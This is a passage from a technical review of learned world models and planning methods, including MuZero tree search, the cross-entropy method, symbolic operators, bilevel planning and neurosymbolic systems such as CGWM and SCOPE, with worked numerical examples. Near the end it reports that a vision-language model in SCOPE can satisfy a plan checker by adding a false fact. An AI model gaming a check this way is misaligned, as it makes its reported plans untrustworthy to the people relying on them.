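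This is a serious limitation for safety. Wang and colleagues note that two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in ways that matter for choosing a safe action. For example, if crossing lava damages only somebody else's property and leaves the reward unchanged, training does not require the model to represent lava and floor differently. The latent state might then lack the information needed to apply a specification that forbids crossing lava. Training error would not reveal the omission, because the model could still predict every reward perfectly.

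### Programs tested against observed transitions

A world model can also be an ordinary program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. WorldCoder, a system from 2024, has a language model write this program in Python. The system tests the program's predictions against the transitions it has recorded and sends any failed cases back to the language model for correction.

Suppose the agent in MiniGrid has opened a yellow door with a yellow key. The language model might first write a program in which any key opens any door. When the yellow key later fails on a blue door, the recorded transition contradicts this rule, and the language model can add the condition that the colours must match. A program can pass every test so far and still be wrong about an untested case. But a person who knows the game could read the program and spot the missing condition before the agent tried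 the blue door.

Such programs normally predict one outcome. PoE-World (2025) allows for chance by combining many small programs, each of which covers one regularity and assigns probabilities to outcomes. The system learns from data how much weight to give each program. If one program gives a ball an 80% chance of going up and a 20% chance of going down, and another with equal weight gives 60% and 40%, the system multiplies the two probabilities for each direction to get 0.48 and 0.08. Rescaled to add up to 1, these give the ball an 86% chance of going up.

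A symbolic model that learns logical rules can need little experience. The system in *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention* (Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues, 2026) uses logical inference instead of a language model. It adds rules when it fails to predict an event and deletes rules whose predictions fail. In a game on a 10-by-10 grid with lava, it had settled on 43 rules by step 23 and reached the goal in its second episode. PPO, a standard method that learns a policy without a world model, first succeeded in episode 129. The rules also worked on a larger grid without further learning.

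That comparison favors the rules, because the system received the state as symbols and people had chosen the types of the basic predicates and the templates for possible rules. Crespo-Fernández and colleagues say that a logic-based learner should be expected to win on grid worlds. Their method also assumes that nothing is hidden or random.

### How the four kinds compare

| | Experience used in the examples | New numbers of objects | Readability | Chance |
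|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph simulators | A million exact single steps for six bodies | Work directly, with some loss of accuracy | Positions are readable, messages are not | One prediction |
| Latent models | 2,541 hours of play (Dreamer 4); 62 hours of robot video after a million hours of other video (V-JEPA 2-AC) | No separate objects to add or remove | Pictures from Dreamer 4; the others need an extra network | Dreamer models draw samples; joint-embedding models make one prediction |
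| MuZero | Very many games against itself or a simulator | No separate objects to add or remove | Only reward, value and policy have a meaning | One prediction |
| Programs and rules | 23 steps in a small grid world | Work directly if the rules are general | A person can read and edit them | One outcome, unless the program includes probabilities |

The amounts of experience are not directly comparable, because the models that needed the least experience also got more help from their inputs. The graph simulators were given exact physical states and the rule learner was given symbols, while Dreamer 4 had to work out everything from pixels.

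### When objects improved the predictions

The Interaction Network shows the clearest gain from object-level structure, and that gain depended on modelling interactions. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with objects taken from video. The researchers trained a joint-embedding model to predict slots, the object vectors that Slot Attention produces, on CLEVRER, the set of videos of colliding objects. A model can do fairly well at this by continuing each object's own motion and ignoring the other objects. To prevent that, they hid the recent history of some objects during training, so the model had to infer it from the others. For instance, if a ball suddenly bounces back, something must have been in its way.

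They then trained the question-answering network from Ding and colleagues on the predicted motions. With no slots hidden, it answered 47.7% of the counterfactual questions correctly. Hiding one slot raised this only to 49.7%, but hiding four of the seven raised it to 68.8%. The slots were the same in every case, so the improvement came from making the model learn how objects influence each other.

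On Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a block into position, the object-based model performed only about as well as DINO-WM, a model that divides the image into small patches. However, it used about 1% as many input numbers and planned more than eight times faster. Push-T involves only one block, so modeling interactions better may not help much.

Extra structure can be unnecessary even within a graph simulator. An earlier system, DPI, needed a special mechanism to keep a floating box rigid in simulated water. GNS only gave the box's particles a different material label, and the box kept its shape.

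## Choosing actions by searching imagined futures

A planner can rarely try every possible sequence of actions in its world model. Even Two Rooms has about 10^24 possible sequences, and a robot arm whose joints can turn by any angle has infinitely many. Planners differ mainly in how they choose which sequences to try.

### Sampling plans and refining the best

The cross-entropy method (CEM) is a common choice when actions are continuous numbers, such as speeds or joint angles. It needs a world model and a score for the end of a rollout, for example how close the predicted latent state is to the encoding of a picture of the goal. It works as follows:

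1. Start with a bell curve, with a mean and a spread, for every number in the plan.
2. Draw many complete action sequences from these curves.
3. Predict the result of each sequence with the world model and score it.
4. Keep the best few sequences, known as the elite.
5. Refit the curves, so that their means and spreads match those of the elite.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then return the final means as the plan.

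Suppose a robot has to slide a cup 30 cm with a single push, and its model predicts that a push of strength s moves the cup 10 × s cm. In the first round, CEM draws the strengths 0.5, 1, 2.6, 3.6, 4.5 and 6. The predicted distances closest to 30 cm are 26 and 36 cm, so it keeps 2.6 and 3.6. The new curve has a mean of 3.1 and a spread of 0.5, so most of the next guesses will fall between 2.6 and 3.6. Real plans contain many numbers and need far more samples. The experiments in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) used 300 sequences per round, an elite of 30, and 30 rounds, or 9,000 rollouts per plan.

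The bell curves can work poorly when there are two good solutions. If half of the elite plans pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, their average runs into the pillar. CEM then needs further rounds in which, by chance, more of the elite plans pass on one side than the other.

The later steps of any plan depend on the least reliable predictions. Model-predictive control (MPC) deals with this by planning the whole sequence, carrying out only the first action or the first few, then taking a new observation and planning again. If a cup meant to slide 30 cm slides only 24, the next plan pushes it the remaining 6. But MPC can't undo a first action that pushes the cup off the table. LeWorldModel used MPC in Two Rooms.

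Andreoni and colleagues' planner for Two Rooms followed the gradient, the direction in which small changes improve the score fastest, instead of using CEM. This needs fewer rollouts, but *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) used CEM, citing noisy gradients and many false optima in latent spaces. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) found that gradient-based planning tended to produce plans that reached the goal only in the model. They then trained the model further on states and actions slightly altered to make its predictions as wrong as possible. After that, gradient-based planning matched or beat CEM in a tenth of the time. The Two Rooms planner didn't have this problem because the rules were exact.

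### Growing a tree of moves

In Go the choices are separate moves, and the average of two good moves is usually not a good move. MuZero, the DeepMind system whose model predicts only reward, value and policy, uses Monte Carlo tree search instead of averaging moves. The search builds a tree in which each branch is a move and each node is a predicted latent state. Each simulation adds one node, and most of the method is about choosing where to add it.

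Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the rule. At each node, the search takes the move with the highest total of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the simulations that have gone through this move, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, n is the number of simulations through it so far, and N is the number through all moves from this node. The factor c is about 1.25 and grows very slowly with N. Suppose 16 simulations have divided among three moves like this:

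| Move | Q | P | n | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.6 | 12 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.38 | **0.88** |
| C | 0.40 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Move A has the best average, but the next simulation goes through B because the search has tried B only three times and the policy network gives it a reasonable probability. The simulation continues down the tree by the same rule until it reaches a move that has no node yet. There the world model predicts the new state and reward, and another network estimates the state's value, so the search doesn't play on to the end of the game. The search then passes the result back up the tree and updates the average of every move on the path. If this simulation returns 0.9, B's average rises to (3 × 0.5 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.6.

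MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. It then picked a move at random, favoring moves that more simulations had gone through. This is safer than picking the move with the highest average value, because a single lucky simulation can produce a high average. The search excludes illegal moves only at the first step. Deeper in the tree, MuZero relies on its policy network having learned to give them a low probability.

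How much the search helped depended on the game. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues let MuZero search for up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training, and it still matched AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules. In Atari, where the policy network played well alone, more simulations improved the scores only slightly, and not at all beyond about 100.

### Planning with preconditions and effects

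A symbolic planner searches over statements instead of vectors. Its world model is a list of operators, each with preconditions that must be true before the action, add effects that become true, and delete effects that stop being true. In *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2022) write the update as

new state = (old state − delete effects) ∪ add effects

Two Rooms needs only three operators if each describes a whole errand instead of a single step:

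| Operator | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | in(agent, left), closed(door) | open(door) | closed(door) |
| Go through the door | in(agent, left), open(door) | in(agent, right) | in(agent, left) |
| Go to the goal | in(agent, right) | at(agent, goal) | nothing |

The first state is {in(agent, left), closed(door)}. Only "press the button" has its preconditions met there, and it leads to {in(agent, left), open(door)}. Now only "go through the door" is possible, which leads to {in(agent, right), open(door)}, and from there the agent can go to the goal. The planner finds this three-step plan without having to choose between actions. The search is this simple largely because the person who wrote the operators had already worked out that the button, the door and the goal are what matter.

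With more objects, many operators can apply in each state, so the planner has to search. Silver and colleagues use A*, a standard algorithm that always extends the partial plan with the lowest sum of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. A program can derive the estimate from the operators, so nobody has to write one for each new domain.

### From symbolic steps to motions

"Press the button" doesn't specify where a robot should stop or how it should get there, and none of the three operators includes the lava. Bilevel planning fills in these details by giving each operator a motion controller and a sampler that proposes the controller's numerical inputs. In *Embodied Lifelong Learning for Task and Motion Planning* (2023), for example, an action for driving to a table takes the coordinates of the stopping point relative to the table.

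Suppose a wheeled robot has to solve Two Rooms in a real building. For "press the button", the sampler might propose a stopping point 40 cm to the right of the button. The planner predicts the result with a second, more detailed world model. If the model predicts that the robot arrives and the door opens, as the operator specifies, the planner moves on to the next operator. If the model predicts a collision or a door that stays closed, the planner tries another stopping point. After a fixed number of failures, it returns to the previous operator and tries different values there. *Learning Symbolic Operators for Task and Motion Planning* (2021) describes this step-by-step comparison as a major benefit of symbolic operators, because the planner can abandon a bad start before spending time on the rest of the plan.

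Some symbolic plans have no workable version. If the robot is carrying a tray wider than the doorway, the preconditions for "go through the door" are met, but no path will work. The planner then tries the symbolic search's next plan, which might be to put the tray down first. Silver and colleagues deliberately include this step because symbols such as open(door) leave out geometry.

In four simulated robot environments, their system learned predicates, operators and samplers from 50 to 200 demonstrations and quickly solved new tasks with more objects and longer plans. However, it had an exact detailed model. *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (2026) uses one network to learn the symbols and a separate one to predict continuous states. The planner checks every symbolic plan with the continuous model, and if none passes, it searches in that model directly.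 This check can be wrong wherever the learned model is wrong.

### Agents that learned how to use their rollouts

CEM, tree search and symbolic planning all treat the model's predictions as accurate. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that learns how much to rely on those predictions. This is the research behind DeepMind's example of the glass on the edge of the table.

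For each possible action, the agent's world model produces one rollout that begins with that action. A small network trained to imitate the agent picks the later actions, so the rollouts resemble what the agent would do. A recurrent network, the rollout encoder, reads the predicted images and rewards of each rollout from last to first and turns them into a vector. The agent's policy receives these vectors and the output of an ordinary network that sees only the current image. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy on rewards in the actual game. If the last images of a rollout are usually wrong, the encoder can learn to ignore them, and if the whole rollout is useless, the policy can rely on the ordinary network.

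The main test was Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. Each level was newly generated with four boxes, so the agent couldn't memorise solutions. It solved 85% of levels with five-step rollouts. A standard agent without a world model solved less than 60% after a billion training steps, and a larger version, with slightly more parameters than the imagination-augmented agent, solved 70%. Weber and colleagues also replaced the world model with one that returned the current image. That agent had the same design and did as much computation but performed far worse, so the improvement came from the predictions.

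Rollouts of 15 steps raised the result above 90% but made the agent much slower. Since a level takes about 50 steps, even these rollouts cover only part of a solution. They can still reveal a move that leaves a box stuck against a wall.

The researchers then gave the agent a deliberately poor world model, a smaller network whose rollouts soon contained missing or duplicated objects. The agent did about as well as before, and even slightly better, which they attributed to chance in how training started. They also tested a version without the rollout encoder, which chose actions by adding up predicted rewards and a value estimate, as conventional planners do. With the accurate model, this version was only about as good as the standard agent, and with the poor model its performance collapsed.

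The researchers also compared the agent with Monte Carlo tree search using a nearly perfect model. Tree search needed about 25,000 simulated steps per level to solve 87% of levels, while the imagination-augmented agent needed 1,400. To solve 95%, tree search needed 100,000 steps, while the agent needed 4,000 when it could play up to ten whole games in the model and carry out one that succeeded. The agent's advantage was efficiency, since tree search reached the same success rates with enough computation and an accurate model.

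*Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* also reports tests on unfamiliar levels. An agent trained on levels with four boxes solved 53% of levels with seven, compared with 23% for the standard agent. In MiniPacman, a maze game with ghosts, the agent used the same world model for five tasks with different rewards and beat the standard agent on all of them.

The same flexibility is a drawback if planning is meant to serve as a safety check. CEM uses a known rule to lower a plan's score when the predicted outcome is bad, but in Weber and colleagues' agent, a trained network determines how much that outcome counts. The agent may therefore push a box into a corner even when its rollout shows the box getting stuck there.

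### Planning before acting and practising in imagination

Weber and colleagues' agent runs its model every time it acts. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this decision-time planning and contrasts it with background planning, in which an agent uses its model to improve itself while not interacting with the real world. Sutton's Dyna and the Minecraft agent that practised inside Dreamer 4 use background planning.

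Only decision-time planning tests a specific action in the current situation. Suppose a robot has practised moving glasses in a million imagined kitchens and now has to lift a glass from a wobbly tray. A policy trained in the background outputs a movement immediately, and if the practice never included a wobbly tray, no later step will catch a mistake. A decision-time planner would first predict what happens to the glass on that tray, although its model may also be wrong about trays.

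### What search adds at the moment of action

MuZero uses its search both to pick moves and to supply the targets that train its policy. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) switched these uses on and off separately in eight tasks, including Go on a small board, Sokoban, Atari games and controlling simulated bodies. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is that of the full system.

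| Where MuZero used its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (training looked one step ahead) | 46.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both during training | 90.3% |
| For both during training, and to choose actions in the final test | 100% |

Searching before each action in the final test added about 10 points, much less than search had contributed during training. It was sometimes crucial, though, in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a two-part pendulum upright. It helped little in Sokoban, which seems to conflict with Weber and colleagues' results. But their standard agent had also trained without a world model, so the comparison doesn't show how well their agent would have done if it had trained with rollouts and been tested without them.

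More search didn't reliably help. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number. Replacing the learned model with the actual game raised the median score by only about 2 points. Searching systematically through every action, instead of following the policy's suggestions, performed very badly even with the actual game as the model. Hamrick and colleagues think this happened because a systematic search tries many actions that the policy rarely takes, and the value network was inaccurate for those actions.

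They also tested trained agents on new mazes in MiniPacman. Searching with the actual game helped, but the agents still performed well below the level they would have reached by training on those mazes. This weakens the hope that planning lets a system handle situations its training didn't prepare it for, at least when the planner depends on a learned policy and value network.

These are all average scores. If looking ahead prevented one disaster in a thousand games, the median would hardly change, so the small gain is weak evidence of how looking ahead affects rare, dangerous actions.

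### Why search can fail even with a good model

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) begins with an imaginary corridor in which one of ten actions leads forward at each step and the other nine lead to a permanent dead end. A planner with a perfect model tries 1,000 random sequences of actions. The probability that at least one sequence gets the first three steps right is 1 − (1 − 1/10³)^1000, or 0.63. For ten steps, it is about one in ten million. This helps explain why such planners often look only three steps ahead and use a value network to estimate the rewards after that.

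The researchers then added the planner from TD-MPC2, a system designed around search, to MR.Q, a similar system that normally acts directly from its policy. The planner helped TD-MPC2 on nearly all tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that walk, run or balance. It made MR.Q worse on every task, although the two world models were about equally accurate. MR.Q's value network had learned to estimate the value of actions chosen by the policy. The planner chose different actions, and the network overestimated their value.

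Chang and colleagues' remedy, MRS.Q, trains ten value networks and always uses the lowest estimate. The scores below are averages, and each column has its own scale.

| | Gym | Control Suite | Humanoid without hands | Humanoid with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

With the remedy, search nearly doubled the score for humanoids with hands, the hardest bodies to control, but made little difference on Gym and the Control Suite. Decision-time search doesn't account for all of the gain, because MRS.Q also searches while it collects training data and has more value networks than MR.Q.

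A planner also needs candidates that differ in outcome and a score that can tell them apart. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, studied a robot model that generates actions together with a picture of their predicted result. For each of 48 decisions in simulated household tasks, they drew 16 candidates and carried out every one. Choosing at random led to success in 68.9% of cases, and always choosing the best candidate led to success in 79.2%. In 42 of the 48 decisions, the candidates either all succeeded or all failed, so the choice made no difference.

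Realistic ways of choosing among candidates achieved little of the possible improvement. Over 24 tasks, the robot succeeded in 65.9% of trials with a single candidate and 66.8% when it sampled four and chose the one with the highest value estimate, a difference that could be due to chance. When a small vision-language model judged the pictures instead, it gave all four candidates the same score in 60% of decisions with one prompt and 79% with another. A stronger model might detect more differences.

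CEM's procedure requires it to compare hundreds of futures, but a language-model agent has to decide for itself what to simulate. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine vision-language models an exact copy of their environment to try actions in before taking them. Average success fell for six models, stayed the same for one, and rose by one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Llama 4 Maverick used the copy in almost every task, and its average success fell from 35% to 27%. Requiring the models to simulate before acting made the results even worse.

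The agents often kept replanning without making progress, or simulated a single idea to confirm it instead of comparing several. Since the copy was exact, errors in the world model can't explain these failures. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones may use such a tool much better.

### The time that planning takes

Search can fail to improve decisions when it simulates too few steps. *Learning-Guided Planning in Large Dynamic Action Spaces* (2026) studies a vehicle that recharges wireless sensors and chooses each stop from about 1,125 options. With 32 simulated steps per decision, search was no better than the policy alone. With 128, it produced a small but measurable improvement of about 0.013 on the paper's survival score. The vehicle has nearly seven minutes between decisions, so it has time for the computation.

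Faster robots can't wait for a planner to sample many possible plans, so some researchers train a network to produce the plan directly. In *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026), such a planner was between 1.9 and 16.5 times as fast as LeWorldModel with the cross-entropy method (CEM), because it didn't have to compare many alternatives.

*Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish et al., 2026) kept the search but let the agent choose how long to run it. In the paper's versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the game continues while the agent plans. A small network uses the current state to allot one to four frames to tree search, with 32 simulations per frame. This did better than any fixed planning time, because careful planning helps in some situations while others require an immediate reaction. During the search, the policy network picks actions without planning, so the agent takes up to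 three untested actions before each planned one.

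## Complete systems from camera image to symbolic plan

Andreoni and colleagues built a system for Two Rooms that covers every step from an image to an executed plan, using a design they call a Concept-Grounded World Model (CGWM). The system needs people to supply complete and correct rules, which few settings outside games have. Other researchers have therefore built systems that learn the rules, invent the predicates or add facts while they act. These systems can work in more settings, but a plan that succeeds in their models is less certain to succeed in the world.

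### An encoder and a set of rules

The CGWM encoder takes a picture of Two Rooms in which each cell is 8 by 8 pixels. It reduces each cell's pixels to one vector and turns that vector into six degrees of truth, one for each concept, such as lava or wall. The same network processes every cell, using only that cell's pixels. This is a form of disentanglement, the architectural change that removed reasoning shortcuts in the experiments with handwritten digits. It works here because the designers knew the position and size of every cell in advance.

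The system represents all its other knowledge in linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of states. In this logic, F means "at some step", G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". For example, "F at_goal" is true of an episode in which the agent reaches the goal. Fuzzy semantics give each statement a degree of truth.

CGWM has no learned predictor. Its transition rules calculate the next symbolic state from the current one. The rule for the agent is:

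agent'(g) = OR_d { [agent(g − d) AND d AND NOT obstacle(g)] OR [agent(g) AND d AND obstacle(g + d)] }

Here agent'(g) is the degree to which the agent will be in cell g at the next step, d runs over the four directions, and an obstacle is a wall or a closed door. The first bracket covers an agent that moves into g from a neighbouring cell, and the second covers an agent that stays in g because an obstacle blocks its way. Suppose the encoder gives "agent" a value of 0.9 in column 5 and "obstacle" a value of 0.1 in column 4, and the action is "west". In product logic, the predicted value for the agent in column 4 is 0.9 × 1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81.

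### Training the encoder

Only the encoder has anything to learn. Its training minimises the sum of four terms:

1. The specification loss compares the encoded episode with three yes-or-no labels: whether the agent reached the goal, whether it stepped on lava, and whether the door opened. If the label for lava is "no" but the encoded images give "F on_lava" a value of 0.8, the loss is −ln(0.2) = 1.61. At a value of 0.1, it would be only 0.11.
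2. The constraint loss penalises encodings that break rules true of every episode, such as "there is exactly one agent".
3. The prediction loss applies the transition rules to the encoding of one image and compares the result with the encoding of the next.
4. The entropy term penalises values close to 0 or 1. Its weight falls to zero over the first half of training, so the encoder doesn't commit itself to a reading too early.

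Many constraints have the form "if A, then B", such as the rule that infers a wall when the agent fails to move. Training would push the encoder to satisfy this rule by never detecting an agent. In product logic, the truth of "if A, then B" is 1 − a + ab, where a and b are the degrees of truth of A and B. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.2, the rule's truth is 0.52. Raising b by 0.1 increases this to 0.58, but lowering a by 0.1 increases it to 0.60. Training would therefore reduce the encoder's confidence in the agent more than it would increase its confidence in the wall.

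Andreoni and colleagues prevent this by treating a as a constant when they compute the encoder's update, so the rule can only raise b. Without this step, the average F1 score for the concepts in Two Rooms fell from 1.00 to 0.25, even with 3,200 training episodes. Without the entropy term, it fell to 0.63.

### Planning by making the goal more true

A plan for Two Rooms is a table of 160 numbers, one for each of four moves at each of 40 steps. CGWM starts with 128 random plans and improves each one 300 times by gradient ascent on the truth of "F at_goal". It adds noise at every round to help the search leave dead ends. It then takes the best plan and carries out the highest-scoring move at each step.

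Gödel logic was the best fuzzy logic for planning but the worst for learning. An encoder trained with it scored only 0.18, because Gödel logic passes the training signal to very few values at a time. In planning, Gödel logic with added noise found better plans than product logic. On levels with three times the usual lava, it solved 88.4% of instances, compared with 68.6% for product logic. Andreoni and colleagues could combine the two logics because both use the same formulas.

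An ordinary search would be more reliable than gradient ascent in such a small game, because it could go through all of the combinations of agent position and door state (at most 270) almost instantly. Every test level had a solution within 40 moves, yet CGWM solved only 96.3% of the standard levels, with most failures on those that needed long plans. Since the encoder was almost perfect, the search probably caused most of these failures. The researchers chose gradients because they hope to add continuous quantities to the model later.

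### What the comparison with LeWorldModel measures

The table shows the percentage of instances that CGWM and the purely neural LeWorldModel each solved. In Ice Slider, the second game, the agent slides across an 8-by-8 grid until it hits a rock or the edge, and must stop on the goal.

| Test | CGWM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Two Rooms without lava | 100% | 37.8% |
| Two Rooms with a door that keeps opening and closing | 94.9% | 7.2% |
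| Ice Slider, up to 20 moves | 100% | 69.1% |
| Ice Slider, only as many moves as the shortest solution | 100% | 3.6% |

CGWM had the complete rules of each game, while LeWorldModel had to learn them from 3,200 episodes. LeWorldModel had more help in other respects. It received a reward at every image, including 0.5 for first pressing the button and −1 for stepping on lava, and it trained for four times as many steps as CGWM. It also replanned every five moves. The researchers changed its design to use a separate vector for each cell. With the original single vector, its predictions lost track of the agent and the door within ten steps.

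Replanning probably helped little with the changed door, because a new image corrects a wrong position but not a wrong model of how the door works. The result without lava is more informative, since LeWorldModel had trained on exactly that game and still failed on most levels. The 3.6% on Ice Slider comes from an unusually strict test, in which one wasted move makes success impossible. When LeWorldModel had moves to spare, it could often recover from its mistakes.

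These results show how much correct rules help a planner, but not that a symbolic system learns a game's dynamics better than a neural one, because CGWM didn't learn any dynamics. Retraining LeWorldModel on the new door, or giving CGWM a rule with a mistake in it, would make the comparison fairer.

### Why the plans avoid lava

The goal formula doesn't mention lava. The plans avoid it because touching lava ends the episode before the agent reaches the goal, which Andreoni and colleagues attribute to the transition rules. However, the transition rules in their appendix stop the agent only at walls and the closed door. The rule that lava ends an episode is listed among the training constraints. With the printed transition rules alone, an imagined agent could walk across lava and still reach the goal.

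The test with extra lava suggests that the program applied the lava rule when it planned. Those levels have 18 lava cells among about 84 floor cells. A 14-cell route chosen without regard to lava would avoid it only about 3% of the time, yet CGWM solved 88.4% of the levels. Still, a safety argument of this kind depends on a single rule in a list, and somebody has to check that the planner uses it.

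If it does, a plan that reaches the goal in the model also avoids lava in the game, provided that the encoder has found every lava cell on the route and the agent always moves as the rules predict. On a slippery floor, the agent could end up on lava even if the encoder had detected it correctly. The argument doesn't cover plans that fail in the model. CGWM carries out its best plan even if that plan never reaches the goal, and it has no shield to block a step onto lava. The results don't distinguish between failed episodes in which the agent ran out of moves and those in which it ended on lava.

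### Learning the rules from images

Ajith and Chamzas's STRIPS-WM learns its rules from recorded triples of image, action and next image. A network gives each image a short code, and is trained so that the next code can be predicted from the current code and the action, and the action can be inferred from two successive codes. Images with the same code count as the same state, and the recorded actions link these states into a graph.

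A solver finds true-or-false variables, and preconditions and effects for each action, that fit this graph. An ordinary search can then plan from a picture of the start to a picture of the goal.

Preconditions are hard to learn because the recordings contain only successful actions, so a model in which every action is always possible fits them all. Ajith and Chamzas therefore treat an action as impossible in a state if the recordings from that state don't include it, but let the solver make exceptions for a penalty. Without this assumption, the solver merged everything into two states and planning success fell to 0%. In a simulated table-setting task, the model learned without the assumption allowed 6,864 untried combinations of state and action, compared with 9 for the model learned with it.

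With the assumption, STRIPS-WM solved every test problem in a block-stacking task and in a version of the table-setting task that used real photos. The network had split the 71 arrangements in the photos into 111 states because some photos of the same arrangement looked different, and the solver merged them back into 71. Searching the unmerged graph directly solved only 93.5% of the problems. The researchers checked the plans against a hand-built map of the recorded arrangements rather than running them on a real robot.

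In the simulated table-setting task, success declined as plans got longer, even though the model reproduced every recorded transition exactly. Ajith and Chamzas prove only that the model agrees with the recordings, and they state that this doesn't guarantee that a plan will work. The learned rules are also hard for a person to check because the variables have no descriptive names. In one model, for example, the robot may pick up the lemon from place 1 if b18, b28 and b33 are true.

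Treating untried actions as impossible is cautious but can make plans longer than necessary. In one example, the robot needed 20 actions to rearrange the table when four would have been enough, because the shorter plan passed through an arrangement that never occurred in the recordings. The system also can't represent arrangements outside its recordings. When a simulated robot arm carried out the plans, it could recover from a failed grasp if the object was still in a known place, but not if the object landed between two places, because the variables then became unreliable. The system can't handle a new object without more data either, because it treats "pick the lemon from place 1" and "pick the mug from place 1" as unrelated actions.

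### Inventing predicates after failures

*VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot learner whose predicates have names and apply to new objects. People supply basic skills, such as picking and placing, and a program that lists the objects and their positions. The learner starts with few predicates beyond those in its goal. It makes a plan, tries it, and records where each skill worked and where it failed. A vision-language model then receives examples of both and writes short Python programs that might explain the difference.

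One of these programs, Holding, checks whether a robot is holding a particular block. It first reads the position of the robot's fingers and returns "false" if the hand is open. Otherwise it crops the image and queries the vision-language model about whether the robot is holding that block. The query also includes the previous image and action, because the robot's arm may hide what it is gripping. Other programs build on existing predicates. For example, OnPlate returns "true" if a block is on the plate or on another block that is on the plate.

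Many of the proposed predicates are useless, so a search keeps a small set that best predicts when skills succeed. The learner trained on 5 to 20 tasks in each of five simulated settings, then was tested on tasks with more objects. It solved nearly all of them, about as many as a planner with hand-written predicates and rules. In one setting, it had to discover that a machine starts only when both sides of a balance hold the same number of blocks. A version limited to the listed object features, such as positions, couldn't reliably tell whether a jug was inside a coffee machine.

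"Solved" has a weaker meaning here than in CGWM's tests, however, because the robot could try up to eight plans per task, or 100 in the coffee setting, and only one had to work. Liang and colleagues expect some plans to fail, either because a skill can't be carried out or because every skill works but the goal remains unmet. They also keep preconditions simple so that the learner is optimistic about actions it hasn't tried. STRIPS-WM makes the opposite assumption. Optimism lets the robot discover shortcuts and new mechanisms, but it also means that the robot learns which actions are dangerous by trying them.

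Crespo-Fernández and colleagues tested a rule learner on a grid with lava. When something unexpected happens, the learner fills in general templates for rules, such as "X is related to Y if X is related to some Z and Z is related to Y". If part of a template matches no known predicate, it invents one. It formed a predicate for moving this way and used it in two rules, one for changing position and one for dying in lava. It had to fail once before it reached the goal, which matters little in a game that starts again. But the rules that remain are only those that experience hasn't yet contradicted.

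Later systems invent predicates or actions to fill other gaps. *ExoPredicator* (2025) also has a vision-language model propose predicates, then selects among them by scoring how well they support planning. *PDDL-ART* (2026) deals with facts that no single image can show. In an oil change, the cap is screwed onto the engine at both the start and the end, so a planner that tracks only whether the cap is fastened would find nothing to do. The task needs a predicate such as IsOpenedOnce. In *TANDEM* (2026), the vision-language model also invents actions that a person carries out by remote control, such as opening a box. The robot can then plan for tasks that include steps it can't do itself, but a vision-language model still judges from an image whether the box is open.

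### Facts that are uncertain or missing

CGWM assumes that one image shows every relevant fact. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) gives an example where this assumption fails. A radio stands behind a robot's empty gripper, and the vision-language model concludes that the robot is holding the book it is supposed to put on a shelf. The proposed system keeps a probability for each predicate and looks for a plan that is likely to work across the possible situations. It therefore gives a probability that the plan will work instead of a definite answer, and that probability is only as accurate as the model's estimates. The system also needs a predicate for the uncertain fact.

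SCOPE, from Zhan and colleagues, can start with an incomplete description and add facts after actions fail. A vision-language model lists the objects and facts it finds in a simulated home and writes a plan. A standard program then checks each step and reports any action whose preconditions aren't met. If the plan passes, the system tries it in the simulator, which reports anything that goes wrong. The vision-language model uses both reports to correct the plan and the list of facts. SCOPE also keeps a memory of which facts tend to be missing when a particular action fails.

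People still write SCOPE's list of possible predicates and actions, so it mainly expands its set of known objects and facts. Even so, in the more complex scenes of one simulated household, SCOPE completed 79.4% of tasks when new requirements kept appearing, while NESYC, the earlier system, completed 50.9%.

The two kinds of feedback correct different errors. The checking program can identify a missing precondition but has no information about the real scene. If it rejects a plan because the list doesn't include a statement that the robot can pick up a certain pan, the vision-language model can satisfy the checker by adding that statement, even if it is false. Zhan and colleagues warn that corrections based only on the checker can make the description less accurate. With the checker alone, 86.5% of the descriptions were complete enough for a classical planner to find a valid plan, compared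 with 80.2% with execution feedback alone and 92.6% with both. Execution feedback would help a real robot less, because no simulator would report why an action had failed.

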